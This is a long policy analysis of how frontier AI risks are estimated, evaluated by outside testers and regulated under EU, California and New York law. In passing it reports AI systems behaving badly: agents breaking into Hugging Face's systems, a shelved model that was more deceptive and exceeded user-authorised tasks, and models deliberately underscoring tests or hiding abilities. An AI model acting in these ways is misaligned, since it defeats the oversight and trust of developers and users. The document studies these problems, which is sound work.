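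The experts disagreed most about quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers or the damage from an attack. Their estimates of these quantities spread further apart as the imagined AI became more capable. A few very high estimates can then dominate the average. If eight experts expect AI to multiply losses by 1.5 and the ninth expects a factor of 100, the average is about 12 and the median is 1.5. Neither figure represents the group well, and a reader who saw only one of them would not know that the experts disagreed.

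Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as they might if they took their colleagues' disagreement seriously. The correlation between range width and distance from the average was 0.38 on average, but varied by expert from 0.08 to 0.8. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline without AI, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability.

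Because experts are scarce, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented specialists and used its answers for all nine scenarios. In the one scenario that human experts had also assessed, its probability estimates were within 6% of theirs on average. Its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the resulting increase in total risk was in some cases less than a tenth of the increase based on the human estimates. If the human experts were right, the published losses may be too low. Claude also sometimes predicted that attackers would gain less from an AI model that could solve harder tasks than from a less capable one.

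Another objection to simulated experts is that they are language models estimating the danger of language models. Jackson and colleagues warn that more capable models could give biased answers or work against the purpose of the assessment, and they recommend combining simulated estimates with human oversight.

### Whether the experts are right

Experts can agree and still be wrong, but organisers can test experts' calibration directly by asking questions with known answers. If a well-calibrated expert gives 90% ranges for 20 known quantities, about 18 of the ranges should contain the true value. Only about once in 2,400 such tests would 12 or fewer contain it. Cooke's method, an established procedure, gives more weight to experts who do well on such questions. SaferAI's study did not include this kind of check.

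The best-known forecasts of how AI affects biological risk come from a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records. The median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most of the experts did not expect AI to reach that level before 2030, but testing showed that o3 had already done so in 2025.

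The forecast of when AI would pass the test proved wrong within months. Nobody can check the forecast about epidemics this way, because such epidemics are too rare. The error about when AI would pass the test also doesn't show that the experts were wrong about what would happen after that.

Other evidence gives some reason to doubt the fivefold increase, though. In Active Site's laboratory trial, many of the expert forecasters had expected AI to help novices more than it did. Experts may therefore have underestimated how soon AI would get high test scores and overestimated how far those scores would translate into practical success. In an estimate of total risk, these errors would partly cancel out, and the estimate might look accurate by luck. Trials of single steps are more useful for finding such errors, because researchers can compare the result with the experts' estimate for that step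 before using that estimate in the risk model.

### Explicit assumptions and false precision

Supporters of numerical estimates argue that numbers make it easier to see what people disagree about. Two assessors who both call a risk "moderate" may have very different probabilities in mind. If they write down the number of attackers, the chance of success and the damage, they can see which figure they disagree on and look for evidence about it. Numbers also make it possible to compare AI with other dangers. US aviation rules, for example, require that failures which would prevent a safe landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight.

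Critics answer that a number can look much better founded than it is. Some workshop participants doubted that detailed models are worth building from sparse data, because one poorly supported assumption can change the results greatly. The Reactor Safety Study had decades of engineering behind it and still understated its uncertainty. A developer that wants to release a model also has an incentive to underestimate the risk. It can choose a slightly lower but defensible value for each of several inputs and arrive at a much lower total. Halving the value for each of the four steps in the earlier example would cut the expected number of attacks by a factor of 16.

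Avoiding numbers doesn't remove these problems, since a developer can also choose the word "low" because it is convenient, and outsiders then have no inputs to examine. Publishing the whole range and the assumptions behind it is a better safeguard. For instance, if a regulator would accept at most 0.1 successful attacks a year, a range of 0.002 to 1.25 shows that the assessor can't yet say whether the model is acceptable, and the width of each input's range shows what to measure next.

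This matters for the EU's Code, which calls for developers to model and estimate severe risks with "state of the art" methods but, as the workshop paper notes, doesn't specify which methods qualify. Current risk models can show which assumptions matter and, more tentatively, rank safeguards, but they aren't good enough for a developer to justify a release by citing a single estimate just below a limit.

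## Outside evaluators and reviews of company documents

The developer that chooses the inputs to a risk estimate usually also runs the tests that produce them. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced every evaluation cited in 75 system cards, the documents where developers describe a model's abilities and risks. Of the 519 evaluations it mapped, 68% were the developers' own. The same few outside organisations tested models for several companies, and in some cases a developer helped fund the organisation testing its model. These counts rely on what evaluators and funders disclose.

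### What an outside evaluator adds

According to the Frontier Model Forum, outside assessment can confirm a developer's result, test the same claim by an independent method, or supply expertise that the developer lacks.

Rerunning a test catches mistakes in how it was run, such as a wrong setting, but not faults in the test itself, such as the wrong filename in Intercode. Suppose a developer's test has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous capability. If an outsider designs a separate test with the same chance of missing it, and the two fail independently, both will miss it 4% of the time. If the outsider instead reuses the developer's questions and software, and faults in these account for 15 of the 20 percentage points, both will miss it a little over 15% of the time, so the second test adds very little.

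Each developer chooses its own test settings, which makes results hard to compare. Outside evaluators can also help with this by testing different developers' models in the same way. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* proposes that companies give their private tests to outside organisations, which would run them on many developers' models and publish the scores but not the questions.

Conflicts of interest matter most when someone has to decide whether a test was thorough enough. A developer may, in good faith, stop trying to elicit capabilities once the results look reassuring, while an outsider with no model to sell has less reason to stop there.

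### Access, time and information

If evaluators have only the same access as ordinary users, their failure to find anything dangerous is weak evidence of safety, because there are far more users and they have far more time. The 2024 forum post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* therefore argues that evaluators should get more access than users will. A company could give them a version of the model without safety filters or refusal training, and let them train it further. If they still can't draw out a dangerous capability, users probably can't either. Evaluators need full access to assess what a thief could do with a stolen model, because the thief would have full access too.

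*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time. With more access, they would miss fewer dangers. The EU's Code calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term.

Some testers told Axios in July 2026 that they now had days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. They often shared a single connection to it, with a cap on use. If the cap allowed 1,000 independent trials a day, three weeks without a failure would put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about one in 7,000. Three days without a failure would put it at about one in 1,000. If four testers split the cap equally over those three days, the bound from each tester's own trials would be about one in 250.

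Cost also limits what outside evaluators can test. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request to build a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark using serious, unpublished software flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the Russian and North Korean governments also bid for it. At those prices, forty flaws, matching the number of Cybench tasks in the institutes' joint exercise, would cost $2 million to $4 million before any testing.

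Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, and a developer could record them if the test runs on its computers. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that outside evaluation needs arrangements that protect both the developer's model and the evaluator's test.

Researchers who work without a company's invitation are in the weakest position. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered them comprehensive protection, and that company policies often discouraged their work. For instance, a researcher who tries to break a model's safeguards might lose access for violating the terms of use. The brief recommends a safe harbour to protect people who do such research in good faith.

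### From final tests to embedded evaluators

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and evaluators cannot examine those procedures by testing the model alone. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to become an embedded evaluator, one that works inside a company. The breach still supports the conclusion, because a test before release would never have included the internal research model behind most of the attack.

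Apollo Research (2026) had already argued in May that evaluation awareness makes deeper access necessary, including access to a model's internal workings.

In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors. Evaluators can see that material and publish their conclusions. METR will publish its risk assessments, though Anthropic can require it to remove certain sensitive details.

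On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of the pledge OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September to embed evaluators with the same access as employees.

The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states the main reservation about these arrangements. Suppose embedded evaluators read 1,000 transcripts of agents at work and find no serious misconduct. If the company picked the transcripts, the result is almost no evidence about the rest. With the same access, evaluators who drew the transcripts at random from all internal use could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about three in 1,000 contain misconduct that a reader would notice. EconoTimes reports that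 Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, likewise stresses evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests alongside access.

### How independent the evaluators are

More than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to have full editorial control and to disclose conflicts of interest. They say AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings. They also want each company to embed several organisations and let them say publicly where they disagree.

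An evaluator could meet the financial conditions and still depend on the company. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, by METR, lists many of METR's evaluations as partnerships with developers. METR takes no payment for these evaluations, but it receives access to models and free use of them. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies grant access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". Chan thinks this causes the short testing windows and limited connections.

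Control over publication is a subtler form of influence. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes an arrangement in which evaluators could publish independently, but only after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted the text. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but without a deadline the company could block publication indefinitely. Redaction is open to similar misuse, since readers can't tell whether the company removed dangerous instructions or an embarrassing result. Evaluators could reduce the doubt by stating how much the company removed and why.

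Government evaluators don't need developers' money, but they can come under political pressure. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the White House's involvement has raised concerns about the independence of the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the US government's evaluator. The centre is part of the Commerce Department, but its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

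Other critics suspect evaluators of the opposite bias, exaggerating dangers they already believe in. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some evaluators have been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long funded work on catastrophic AI risk. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that money for evaluation comes from a small set of recurring sources, which gives the worry about funding some support but doesn't show that any particular result is wrong. Publishing the data and methods and widening the range of funders would help against either bias.

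### Whether companies act on what outsiders find

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, is the most systematic attempt to find out whether outside evaluations change anything. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They classed 211 of the reports' 1,120 distinct findings as adverse, meaning they concerned an identifiable model or developer and might pose a credible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks.

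Of these findings, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. For each, the researchers looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and explicitly linked it to the finding. They found no such response for 154 of the 179, or 86%.

This strict definition measures public acknowledgement as much as action. The documented response rate would be 14%, as in the study, if companies fixed only 14% of the problems and always credited the outside finding, but also if they fixed 56% and gave credit in a quarter of those cases. Casper and colleagues therefore conclude only that there is a lack of public evidence that companies respond consistently.

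There is some evidence of fixes that companies might not have announced in this way. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* reports the US government centre's statement that its work with Anthropic and OpenAI had uncovered vulnerabilities, which the companies later patched. The study can also overcount fixes, because a documented response may not have solved the problem. But outsiders cannot check whether a fix works if the company does not disclose it.

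Governments responded even less forcefully. Casper and colleagues documented that policymakers made some use of 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action. By contrast, oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance have formal procedures for making companies respond and for following up. If AI developers had to answer each significant finding in writing, even just to reject it, a later study could distinguish undisclosed fixes from inaction.

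### Releases that tests have changed

Safety tests can stop a model's release. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

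OpenAI gave up a planned release after the model failed its tests, which is stronger evidence that tests matter than a promise in a safety framework. But the tests were OpenAI's own, so outsiders can't tell whether the standard was demanding or the model was unusually bad, and they don't know how many other models narrowly passed. The decision also doesn't show that the tests were valid, because a model can fail a poor test, and a model better at deception might have passed these.

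OpenAI says that outside work has also shaped its deployment decisions. This work includes independent tests, reviews of the company's methods, and sessions in which specialists try a model on tasks from their own field. To show that an outside test had changed a decision, the company would have to record its intended decision before seeing the result. It could then publish that record with its final decision.

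### Grades for safety frameworks

Reviewers who can't observe a company's decisions can examine what it has promised. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published a score for each company on each criterion, 780 in all, with supporting quotations and their reasoning, so others can dispute individual scores.

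Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice among the twelve companies on every criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
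| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The ceiling is highest for governance, perhaps because companies can copy committees, audits and risk officers from other industries. It is lowest for analysing and evaluating risks, where the methods are immature. No company scored as much as 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most scored near zero on committing to look for unknown risks. Many used phrases such as "may consider", which left them free to decide either way. Several measured their own risk against that of competitors, a practice that would allow all companies to lower their standards together if every company adopted it.

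A low grade partly reflects the choice of criteria, which follow an earlier proposal by Siméon Campos and colleagues. Campos is also an author of the grading study. A company that disagrees with that proposal will score badly even if its own approach is sound. The reviewers also acknowledge that scoring is subjective and that they graded the presence of commitments, not their quality.

The most important limit of these reviews is that they graded documents rather than conduct. A company could ignore an excellent framework or do careful work under a vague one. Anthropic had the highest score, yet it overlooked evaluations in its monitoring work, including those in which its models broke into outside systems. Clear commitments are still valuable because outsiders can check whether a company kept them, which they can't do with a promise to act "as appropriate".

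Newer frameworks are more complete but have some of the same gaps. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published updates to their frameworks. The updates sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the decision.

Reviewers can ask more specific questions about the reports that accompany a model. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared three detailed reports with STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, to see which parts of the method developers described or left out. *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* criticises one OpenAI report for a gap in its reasoning. OpenAI concluded that its models gave novices no meaningful help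 in creating biological threats, although its tests suggested that the models were more capable than human experts. Both could be true, as Active Site's trial later suggested, but OpenAI didn't explain how it had reached its conclusion or what result would have changed it, so readers couldn't judge whether the conclusion was justified.

### Whether auditing comes too early

An auditor checks a claim against a standard. Cotra, who works at METR, argues that the field has neither precise enough claims nor a standard for loss of control, the risk that AI systems escape human authority. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but training may have taught their models only to do well on those benchmarks. Cotra therefore wants outsiders to produce new evidence before they try to certify anything. They would form hypotheses about a company's models and practices, find ways to test them,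 and publish as much of the data as they can.

Publication matters in this argument because competitors find it legally and socially difficult to share details in private, so they learn mainly from one another's public reports. It would also let scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from fast development, join the discussion, and let readers judge whether an evaluator had done good work or had been too friendly to its host. METR's own report on the Hugging Face breach was only partly open, since it described its methods but did not include the prompts or code.

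Evaluators have made similar disclaimers before. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything. UK AISI judged the science too new for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe, but still valued them as a snapshot of a model's capabilities and vulnerabilities.

The opposing view is that methods become settled through outside testing. Researchers ran tests, examined the results, and learned that automated judges were too lenient and that a faulty benchmark can hide a model's ability. They would have found neither problem if they had waited for an agreed theory. Cotra can accept most of this, since the investigations she proposes are a kind of outside testing. The remaining dispute is over how much authority the results should carry. If a company can call a model "audited", the public may take that as proof of safety, but no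 current method can prove that a model is safe.

A more optimistic commentary in Fortune (2026) compares independent verification with financial auditing, and argues that the expertise already exists but no system requires or rewards its use. Such a system could also give insurers a trusted basis for covering catastrophic AI risks. The comparison holds for matters of record, since an auditor could check today whether a company ran the tests it reported, whether its monitors covered every internal agent, or whether it slowed training when it said it had. It fails for judging whether a model is safe enough, because accountants have agreed rules for what counts as a correct entry, while AI evaluators have no equivalent rules for the chance of losing control.

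*Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* argues that evaluation regimes let companies continue until somebody else proves that a system is dangerous, when the companies should have to prove that it is safe. The weakness of today's methods strengthens this objection, because a release can now go ahead when a test is too crude to detect a danger, whereas a developer who had to prove safety would have to wait. But if developers had to prove safety to a high standard with today's methods, they probably could not release any highly capable model, even a safe one.

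## How legal duties can be written when the methods are immature

Lawmakers often regulate a hazard by setting a numerical limit. A driver whose blood alcohol is over the limit breaks the law even if they would have got home safely. The equivalent for AI would be a ban on releasing any model that scores above 50% on a named virology test. The alternative is a flexible obligation, which sets a goal or quality standard and leaves the method open. An example is a duty to assess the risk of biological misuse as well as current science allows.

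A legal rule tied to a specific test is predictable and easy to enforce, but it works only while the test stays valid. Drink-driving limits rest on decades of crash data, and alcohol affects drivers much as it did fifty years ago. An AI test named in law could lose its value within months, because its questions leak into training data or because developers train their models to score just under the limit. If the length of task that models can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow 64-fold in the two years a legislature might need to replace the test.

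A flexible obligation can still apply after any particular test is replaced. But it leaves someone other than the legislature, usually the developer at first, to decide how much testing is enough. The EU, California and New York have all accepted this drawback, though each has added fixed rules about which companies are covered and what they must publish or report.

### What the three laws require

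Article 55 of the EU AI Act has applied since August 2025 to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". They must evaluate their models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including by attacking them to find weaknesses and documenting the results. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models with adequate cybersecurity, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Article does not specify a benchmark or an acceptable level of risk.

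The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the EU AI Act, came into force in July 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement and delayed the duties for many high-risk AI systems, a separate category that includes software for sorting job applications.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the section reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12*, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer defines and assesses its thresholds. The law therefore requires each developer to choose its own thresholds and follow them. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists three further duties: to publish a report before making a new frontier model available, to send assessments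 of catastrophic risk to the state's emergency services office, and to report critical safety incidents.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an earlier version in December 2025 but objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the amendments she signed in March 2026 met her concerns by aligning the Act with California's law. The Act still requires slightly more than California's law in places. A developer's framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, whereas California requires a description of how the developer "approaches" it.

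| | EU AI Act, Article 55 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies | since 2 August 2025 | since 1 January 2026 | from 1 January 2027 |
| Computing used in training | over 10²⁵ operations (creates a presumption) | over 10²⁶ operations | over 10²⁶ operations |
| Heaviest duties | all providers of models with systemic risk | revenue over $500 million | revenue over $500 million |
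| Who chooses the tests | provider, within the state of the art | developer | developer |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | "without undue delay" | 15 days | 72 hours |

Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### Systemic risk and catastrophic risk

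The AI Act uses "systemic risk" more broadly than finance, where the term usually means the danger that one failure spreads until a whole system breaks down. Under the Act, a systemic risk is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the products and companies that rely on a model. The impact may come from the model's reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

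Carey (2025) explains in *Regulating Uncertainty* that capabilities count as high-impact if they match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This definition compares models with each other, not with a set level of danger. A model could be twice as useful to attackers as last year's best model and still not qualify if its rivals had improved faster. The European Commission partly addresses this by including other models with an equivalent impact.

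The amount of computing used in training is a simpler trigger. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, according to the rule quoted in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*. Developers can count operations far more reliably than they can measure danger, but the count becomes a poorer guide to danger as training methods improve. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, then after a little over two years a model that now takes 10²⁶ operations to train would take fewer than 10²⁵. The Act therefore requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary.

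New York defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

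These numbers specify the severity of the harm but not its probability. An assessor who puts the chance of such an incident at one in 1,000 still has to decide whether that is "material". "Expert-level assistance" is just as open to interpretation, and a lawyer could cite evidence either way. OpenAI's o3 outscored most experts at written virology troubleshooting, but the laboratory trial with models of that generation found no clear benefit to novices.

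The Act also excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in a substantially similar form. This exclusion resembles the comparison with ordinary internet access in uplift studies, but it applies only to information. A model can also help by picking the right method out of hundreds or working out why an experiment failed, even when every fact it uses is online.

### Clauses that require the state of the art

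A "state of the art" clause assumes that somebody can identify the best current methods and that they are good enough to be worth requiring. A provider can comply by running the best available test perfectly, even if that test misses three in ten dangerous models. The duty becomes more demanding as the science improves, which can't happen with a fixed pass mark. But the clause sets a standard only for the provider's methods, not for how much risk may remain.

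Article 55 requires protocols that are both standardised and state of the art, but these qualities can conflict. A protocol usually becomes standard after many testers have used it, and by then researchers may have found a better one. A provider could reasonably run both, because the older protocol lets a regulator compare this year's model with last year's, and the newer one may reveal dangers that the older one misses.

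Companies that do much of the leading research also influence what the clause requires of them. A developer that invents a better but expensive test has some reason to keep it secret, because publishing it could oblige the developer to run it on every later model. Research by government institutes and universities weakens this incentive if they have enough access to the models.

### Duties to disclose and report

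Disclosure duties depend less on the science. For them to work, a developer must be able to describe what it did, and someone competent must read the description and act on it. An analysis for the California State Assembly calls SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency to ensure safety and accountability.

New York will require large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A summary can meet that requirement but omit the number of trials, the tools the model had, and the error rate of the automated grader, all of which a reader needs to judge a reassuring score. The rules on redaction are stricter. A developer may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but it generally has to describe what kind of material it removed and why, and it must keep the full text for five years.

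A detailed report may change nothing if nobody has to respond to it. The Belfer Center found no documented company response to most of the significant risks that outside evaluators had published.

What gets reported depends heavily on how the law defines an incident. New York's Act lists four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which involve death, bodily injury or harm on the catastrophic scale described above. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. As far as is known, the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 injured nobody. If the Act had been in force, OpenAI's duty to report the breach would probably have depended on whether the agents had deceived the company in this sense. This makes the definition poorly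 suited to collecting reports of near misses. The state office that administers the Act can consider further reporting requirements, so it could extend reporting without a new law.

Models that a company uses only internally raise a similar problem. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind most of the July attack, so it is debatable whether Article 55 applied to it, although the Article does mention risks that stem from development. New York will explicitly require large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months.

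### Review dates and technical standards

Legislators who set a review date assume that the science will have changed by then and that someone will update the rule to match. California's law provides for yearly state recommendations on updating its definitions (Goodwin, 2025). In New York, developers must review their frameworks at least once a year and explain any material change within 30 days. From 2028 the state office will also report annually on incidents and recommend amendments to the Act.

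A year is a long time at the current pace, and a legislature can ignore a recommendation. Lawmakers could reduce the delay by requiring reviews after certain events as well as on set dates, for example when leading models pass most tasks in a test that developers rely on.

A legislature that delegates to a standards body assumes that experts already agree on enough to write a standard. Under Article 55, a provider can rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard (a European standard requested by the Commission) is published. A provider that follows a harmonised standard gains a "presumption of conformity", which means the regulator starts by assuming that the provider has met the duties the standard covers. Providers that use neither must show that they comply by other adequate means.

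If a harmonised standard contained a poor test, the presumption of conformity would protect every provider that ran it. Experts may also not agree enough to write a good standard. Ziosi and colleagues point out that existing AI standards for risk management mainly address systems built for narrow purposes. For now, a standard for the testing process would be safer than one that names tests. For almost any benchmark, it could require evaluators to report scores on tasks they hadn't used for tuning, to check automated graders against people, and to record the set-ups they discarded.

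### What a safety margin buys and costs

A rule with a safety margin takes effect before a test result reaches the level that worries the assessor. If experts think a model becomes dangerous at a score of 80%, the rule might require extra safeguards from 60%. This approach assumes that the score rises with the danger and that assessors have some idea how far off the score could be.

Suppose developers plan to release 100 models, of which ten are dangerous. A test flags 70% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones, so it misses three dangerous models and wrongly flags nine safe ones. With a lower threshold for flagging, the test flags 90% of the dangerous models and 30% of the safe ones, so it misses one dangerous model and wrongly flags 27 safe ones.

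The margin catches two more dangerous models but also flags 18 more safe ones, or nine safe models for each dangerous one. If developers can't release flagged models, the margin is worth having when missing a dangerous model does more than nine times as much harm as holding back a safe one. That is easy to accept for a model that could help start an epidemic, but harder to accept for one that might make spam slightly more effective.

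The ratio also depends on how many models are dangerous, which nobody knows:

| Dangerous models per 100 | Extra dangerous models caught | Extra safe models flagged | Safe models flagged per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 19.8 | 99 |
| 10 | 2 | 18 | 9 |
| 30 | 6 | 14 | 2.3 |

Nobody knows the true catch rates, because measuring them would require a set of models known to be dangerous. Researchers can build substitutes, such as models trained to hide an ability, but real failures may look different. A regulator that sets a margin today must therefore judge which error is worse using only rough figures.

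Two legal principles pull that judgement in opposite directions. The precautionary principle supports acting against a possible severe harm before the science is certain. Proportionality requires that a rule go no further than is necessary to achieve its aim. They conflict much less if a flag leads to closer examination instead of a ban.

Suppose all 36 models flagged under the stricter trigger take a second test. This test catches 90% of dangerous models, wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, and makes its errors independently of the first. On average, it would confirm about eight of the nine dangerous models and wrongly flag about three of the 27 safe ones. Together, the two tests would miss about two dangerous models and hold back about three safe ones, fewer of each than the original trigger. But if each second test cost as much as Active Site's $1.9 million laboratory trial, all 36 would cost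 about $68 million and take many months.

Some errors can't be corrected by any safety margin. Lowering the trigger from 80% to 60% helps if weak elicitation reduced a model's score by 15 points, but not if the model deliberately scored 20% or the test left out the skill that attackers need.

### Matching the duty to the problem

Ziosi and colleagues sort the open problems in AI risk management into three kinds. Some reflect a lack of scientific or technical consensus. Others arise because AI practice conflicts with or challenges established risk management. The rest are failures of implementation, where people broadly agree on what to do but don't do it. The paper doesn't propose solutions, but its classification is a useful guide to where lawmakers can safely be specific.

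Experts have no agreed way to turn a benchmark score into a probability of harm, so lawmakers who prescribed one would be guessing, and developers would have to repeat the guess. It makes more sense to require developers to publish their reasoning and the range of their estimates, and to set a date for reconsidering the rule. Where the possible harm is severe, a safety margin can provide some protection in the meantime.

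Conflicts between AI practice and established risk management need a different response, because more research may not resolve them. For example, AI developers mostly set their own criteria for acceptable risk, while in aviation the regulator sets them. Who should decide how much risk the public bears is a political question, and a flexible duty that doesn't address it leaves the decision with the developer by default. A legislature could settle at least part of this question with a fixed rule, such as that a competitor's release never makes a risk acceptable.

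Fixed rules work best where a sound method exists but isn't being used. Statisticians have long known how to calculate a confidence interval, yet few benchmark papers include one. A rule requiring every reported score to include the number of trials and a confidence interval would be easy to enforce, and it wouldn't go out of date when the benchmark does.

Many problems are only partly settled. For example, evaluators agree that they should draw out a model's full ability, but not on how much effort is enough. A law could write the agreed part into a fixed rule, such as a duty to record every set-up tried, and leave the amount of effort to a flexible standard. Ziosi and colleagues also warn that an area with few listed problems may be one that researchers have hardly explored, so a short list doesn't show that the area is ready for a pass mark.

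### Whether to wait for better evidence

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53. He agreed that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected to a solution that wasn't informed by an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading. He then asked a group of researchers for advice.

In medicine, evidence-based policy often gives priority to randomised trials. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) consider the science of AI too immature for such a narrow standard, so they also count historical comparisons, modelling, simulations and adversarial testing as evidence. They recommend policies that generate more evidence, including disclosure requirements, protection for whistleblowers and outside testers, and a system for reporting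 harm after release. The report takes no position on any particular bill, but the California Assembly's analysis describes SB 53 as an attempt to implement the report.

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued in 2025 that demands for strong evidence can cause harm, because regulators who may act only on well-documented dangers will neglect those that are hard to study. They noted that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries had used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They wanted the first AI rules to help people identify and study the risks. Bommasani and colleagues make similar proposals, though with a different emphasis.

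People who fear premature rules also have a serious argument, which is that early choices are hard to undo. Bommasani and colleagues show this from the history of the internet and use it to support building in safety early, but it applies equally to a bad rule. Once companies have hired staff and built software to pass a particular test, they have a reason to defend it, and smaller competitors have to pay for similar staff and software even if the test measures nothing useful.

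Much of the disagreement is about what would happen while lawmakers wait. Waiting does little harm if the evidence will arrive anyway. But developers hold most of the data on internal incidents, unpublished tests and real use, and Anthropic found its earliest known intrusion only when it searched old records. Such evidence may never become public unless a law requires it. A few years of waiting also cannot settle how likely rare catastrophes are.

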